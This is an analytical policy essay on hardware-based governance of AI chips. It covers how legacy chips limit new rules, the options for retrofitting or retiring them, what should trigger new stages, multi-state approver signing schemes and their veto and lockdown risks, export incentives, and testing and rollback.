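Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Growth now seems a little slower. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will soon grow at nearly the same rate, so the second row is the best guide for now.

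The last row shows what would happen if the boom ended and companies added only as much computing power each year as they did in 2025. If the stock tripled in 2025, two-thirds of the year-end total was added that year. At that constant rate, legacy chips would still provide a third of all computing power after three years.

The calculation also starts only when every new chip complies, not when a law passes. If manufacturers need two years to redesign their chips and computing power grows 2.5 times a year, legacy chips would provide up to 40% of computing power three years after the law passed, instead of 6.4%. The delay would be longer if the law covered only new designs and let companies keep selling old ones. In an older estimate, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's older generations tend to fall below half of the company's total computing power only about four years after their introduction.

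Some new chips may never comply, for example because a country that makes its own chips stays out of the scheme. If such chips account for 10% of new computing power, the share outside the rules is about 16% after three years and never falls below 10%.

### A small share of a large stock

Legacy chips become a smaller share of the total as new chips are added, but the old chips remain. The world's stock has passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If a requirement took effect at that point, up to 15 million H100-equivalents could still be running outside it three years later. At full speed, 1% of them could reach Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ operations in about 80 days.

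The old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years one legacy chip can do what took 27 at the start. The legacy share could therefore fall to 6% while the danger from those chips, measured against a fixed level of ability, increased.

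*The Open-Weight Paradox* is less concerned about this, noting that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the phase-out of leaded petrol both allowed years of transition. But the comparison understates the risk from AI chips. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a few old refrigerators do little harm, whereas a few per cent of the world's AI chips could train a dangerous model if one developer assembled them.

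Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a better reason not to worry. They expect developers with the most computing power to stay ahead and to use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones. On this view, rules need to cover only the most advanced models, which developers will soon train on new chips. Their argument is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI to fix software flaws, but less so for threats that are much harder to defend against than to create.

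### Four ways to treat legacy chips

| Option | What owners do | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Keep running the chips under the old rules | Small owners | Much computing power stays outside the new rules |
| Retrofit | Install firmware or an added device | Large clusters that engineers can reach | Weaker protection than new silicon |
| Relocation | Move the chips to inspected sites | Chips that cannot take a retrofit | Moving costs and less control for owners |
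| Retirement | Have the chips destroyed at a trusted facility | Worn-out or very insecure chips | Expensive if it comes early |

All four depend on knowing where the chips are. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. They would require registration even for fairly modest data-centre chips, because a register costs little and lets officials add stricter oversight later if those chips prove more dangerous than expected. They acknowledge that a government could press companies to falsify their records.

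A retrofit is realistic for most of the stock because a few companies own it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A regulator could reach that share by negotiating with those five companies. But in a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, the same proportion would leave more than 4 million with other owners, including the smaller providers that smugglers favour.

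Regulators will probably have to exempt graphics cards in home computers, since nobody could recall them all. If regulators also exempt existing data-centre chips, buyers who dislike oversight may pay extra for them and keep them running longer. An expiry date on the exemption would limit this. If regulators instead required immediate retirement, the hypothetical Malaysian provider would have to spend up to $300 million replacing its 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, although it would have had to replace many of them within a few years anyway.

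A reasonable order would be to register all chips first, then retrofit the largest clusters, and then move chips to inspected sites only if they can't be retrofitted and their owner has enough of them to matter. The rest could keep running until the exemption ends.

### What should start the next stage

A fixed date gives manufacturers a target and is hard to ignore. But it can arrive before the technology is ready, as may happen with FlexHEG's own target of 2027. The government must then either halt sales or grant a waiver. If installed computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, chips sold during a two-year waiver would make up 84% of the total by the end of it.

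Legislators could instead wait until a design passes a security test. This avoids requiring something that doesn't work, but the testing may never end. Aarne and Petrie note that engineers cannot verify physical defences as formally as some software, so a cautious examiner can always ask for one more attack. A manufacturer that opposes the requirement also has little reason to submit its best design. A workable test would specify the attacker's budget and the time allowed, because without such limits nobody can say whether a chip has passed. To use illustrative figures, a design might pass if an independent laboratory with $5 million and six months could not unlock chips for less than $10,000 each.

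The third option is to let an agency decide, as the Chip Security Act does with its periodic assessments. Officials can weigh evidence that no legislator could foresee. However, the companies they regulate know far more about the chips, may hire the officials later, and can lobby for another study. These pressures can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. A captured agency can block stronger chips without openly rejecting them, by repeatedly finding that they are not yet appropriate. CNAS recommended a working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and advised by a technical panel from industry and academia. The academics could challenge the companies' claims only if they had access to the designs. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for every delay would also help.

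Finally, a government could wait for signs of greater danger, such as an AI-assisted attack or a model that performs alarmingly well in tests. Users would then bear no burden until there was a clear reason for it. Baker and colleagues cite the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that severe threats can bring rapid international cooperation, even between rivals. But even if countries agreed quickly, hardware ordered after the shock would take 5.5 to 8 years to become widespread, by Ansari's estimates for development and deployment.

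Each trigger suits some decisions better than others. A date works well for starting development and for installing hardware that has already passed a test. Hardware should pass that test before anyone relies on it to justify riskier exports. Evidence of danger is a good reason to start using restrictions, but they must be built into the chips beforehand.

### Installing functions before using them

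A chip can leave the factory with a dormant function, one that stays inactive until a later rule requires it. A dormant licensing mechanism would resemble the features that Intel's customers can unlock after purchase, except that a government could activate it against the owner's wishes.

Building the mechanism into chips in advance makes the transition much faster. Suppose that all new chips carry it from 2028, that governments decide in 2031 to use it, and that installed computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. About 94% of installed computing power could then comply as soon as owners received the necessary update. If manufacturers began redesigning their chips only in 2031 and needed two years, coverage would not reach 94% until 2036.

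The objection to a dormant off-switch is that buyers have only a promise that nobody will activate it without good reason, and a new government may not feel bound by that promise. An attacker might also find a way to activate the switch first. And a function that has never run in ordinary data centres may fail when governments suddenly need it, so inactive functions still need regular trials.

One way to begin is to activate only reporting functions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests three initial rules: chips record large training runs, the most capable models run only on approved machines, and chips check in at regular intervals. It says these rules would not restrict what people build or how they deploy it. That seems wrong, because the second rule limits where a model can run, and a missed check-in would reduce what the chip can do. Only the first rule is pure verification, so it should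 come first if the aim is to earn users' trust.

Aarne and Petrie consider a stronger guarantee, which they call a ratchet, that the rules on a chip can only become more permissive after purchase. In the simplest version, owners can refuse any update, so they would accept only those that gave them more options. This protects owners, but it also lets them refuse security repairs and rules out dormant restrictions.

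A ratchet therefore suits a regime that starts out strict. In the scenario Aarne and Petrie describe, a major incident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. At first, new chips block all large computations except approved ones and go only to data centres that run existing models. Governments then add exceptions as they learn what is safe. This is one of the few detailed accounts of how later stages could give users more freedom, but it depends on a shock severe enough that users accept very little freedom at the start.

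### Who may change the rules

FlexHEG's designers would rather control changes than forbid them. In the basic arrangement Aarne and Petrie propose, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, governs every chip in the scheme.

1. The manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in the chip's guarantee processor during assembly.
2. All the approvers must sign each new version of the rules, so any of them can veto it.
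3. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months. Early versions might last only a month, so that engineers can correct mistakes quickly.
4. An owner who has not installed a new version by then finds that the chip locks down.
5. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

The veto stops one bloc from using the rules against another, for example by slowing a type of chip that mainly its rival uses. But it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk limit how strict the rules can be. Adding more approvers slows agreement and probably brings in one that tolerates even more risk. Smaller countries could share one seat, which would give them some influence without adding dozens of vetoes.

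Extensions create a less obvious weakness. Suppose three approvers all sign a stricter version, and then one secretly signs an extension of the old version for its own data centres. Those chips cannot tell that a newer version exists, so they keep running under the looser rules. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier to block an extension and shut down everyone's chips. With *n* approvers and *m* signatures needed, any *m* of them can secretly keep the old rules, and any *n* − *m* + 1 can force a lockdown by refusing to sign. For three approvers:

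| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers needed to keep old rules secretly | Approvers needed to force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Two signatures look like the best compromise, but two approvers could still threaten the third. A lockdown would be especially dangerous if one approver had found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it could then disable only its rivals' computers by refusing to sign.

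Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences. First, chips could report which version they run, although an owner might secretly run chips it claims were lost in transit. Second, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. The details of the second method still need research.

They also want to limit what even a unanimous group can do. A chip in a small cluster with slow outside connections could always run any computation, and approval for some uses, such as running a model known to be safe, could become irrevocable. They compare this baseline to a bill of rights. The baseline would make a lockdown much less harmful, but they think it would be very difficult to build into early versions. A ban on rules that unfairly target one country would be even harder, since nobody knows how to define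 unfairness precisely enough for a chip to check.

If the scheme uses operating licences, Aarne and Petrie would let a signature from any one of several major states keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects users well against political shutdowns but works poorly for export controls, because a chip smuggled to China could run with a Chinese signature.

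These safeguards also depend on who can amend them. *Technical Options* notes that an update could change which parties approve later updates. If that kind of change is easier to make than others, a group could remove a rival's veto and then impose rules the rival would have blocked.

### Rewards for better protection

Chip firms have little reason to pay for strong security that most customers do not request. CNAS therefore proposed in January 2024 that the Commerce Department make "advance export market commitments". The idea comes from vaccine policy, where governments have promised to buy a vaccine if a company develops it. Under this proposal, the government would promise access to foreign markets if a company built specified security features. It might agree to stop refusing almost all licences for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to new countries.

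Commerce could allow more exports as chips became better protected against tampering. CNAS recommends basing licences on both the destination and the chip's security features, so that officials first rely on a security mechanism in places where an attack on it is unlikely. For instance, Commerce might accept software location checks for Germany, require seals and inspections for Malaysia, and consider riskier destinations only for chips that disable themselves after tampering. A Malaysian provider could then choose between accepting inspections and waiting for an individual licence.

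The US Validated End User programme is one precedent for conditional access. Since 2007, it has let approved companies, at first in China, receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* also describes why a manufacturer might doubt a longer promise. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered easier access to approved data centres, and the government withdrew it that May. A company that needs up to four years to develop a secure chip would want a commitment that outlasts one administration, perhaps in a statute or a contract with compensation.

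The incentive also has to be larger than what companies can gain by lobbying. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD got permission to sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, without adding any new security features. Companies have less reason to build more secure hardware if they can get access to a market by sharing revenue.

### Testing first, and being able to go back

CNAS wants public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and adversarial testing, in which hired experts try to defeat the mechanism. It suggests starting with a prize for breaking the security features of chips already on sale. This would be cheap and would not have to wait for new hardware. But a lack of bounty reports is, by itself, only weak evidence that a chip is secure, because a smuggler or an intelligence agency may value a flaw more than the prize and keep it secret.

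Aarne and Petrie suggest extending the tests to the factory by examining a random one in every thousand finished devices. The chance of picking at least one altered chip would be about 10% if an attacker slipped 100 into production, about 63% for 1,000, and over 99% for 5,000. These figures assume that examiners would recognise any altered chip they examined, which may require expensive imaging of its circuits. Aarne and Petrie also want to publish the inspection procedures and pay teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them. Keeping the procedures secret would protect little, since the most dangerous attackers are the member states, which would know them anyway.

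Even a well-tested stage can fail, for example if enclosures destroy too many working chips, so the rules should include a way to return to the previous stage. Rollback protection, which stops owners from reinstalling old firmware, would also prevent this return, so the authority would have to reissue the old rules under a new version number. In FlexHEG's basic arrangement, all the approvers would have to sign that version, so any one of them could block it. If the failed version were left to expire, the chips would lock down rather than revert to the old rules.

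Different FlexHEG updates can require different numbers of signatures, so a return to the previous rules could require only a majority. Approvers would have to agree in advance on this requirement and on the evidence that would justify a return, such as false alarms above a set rate. They would also have to keep the earlier stage's inspectors and landmark servers in service until the new stage had proved reliable.

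Exports are the hardest step to reverse. If Commerce allows 100,000 chips into a risky country because they have a new enclosure, and someone then learns to open it, Commerce can stop further sales but cannot retrieve the chips. It would be safer to approve a few thousand at first, let independent teams attack the same model of enclosure for a year, and raise the limit only if it holds.
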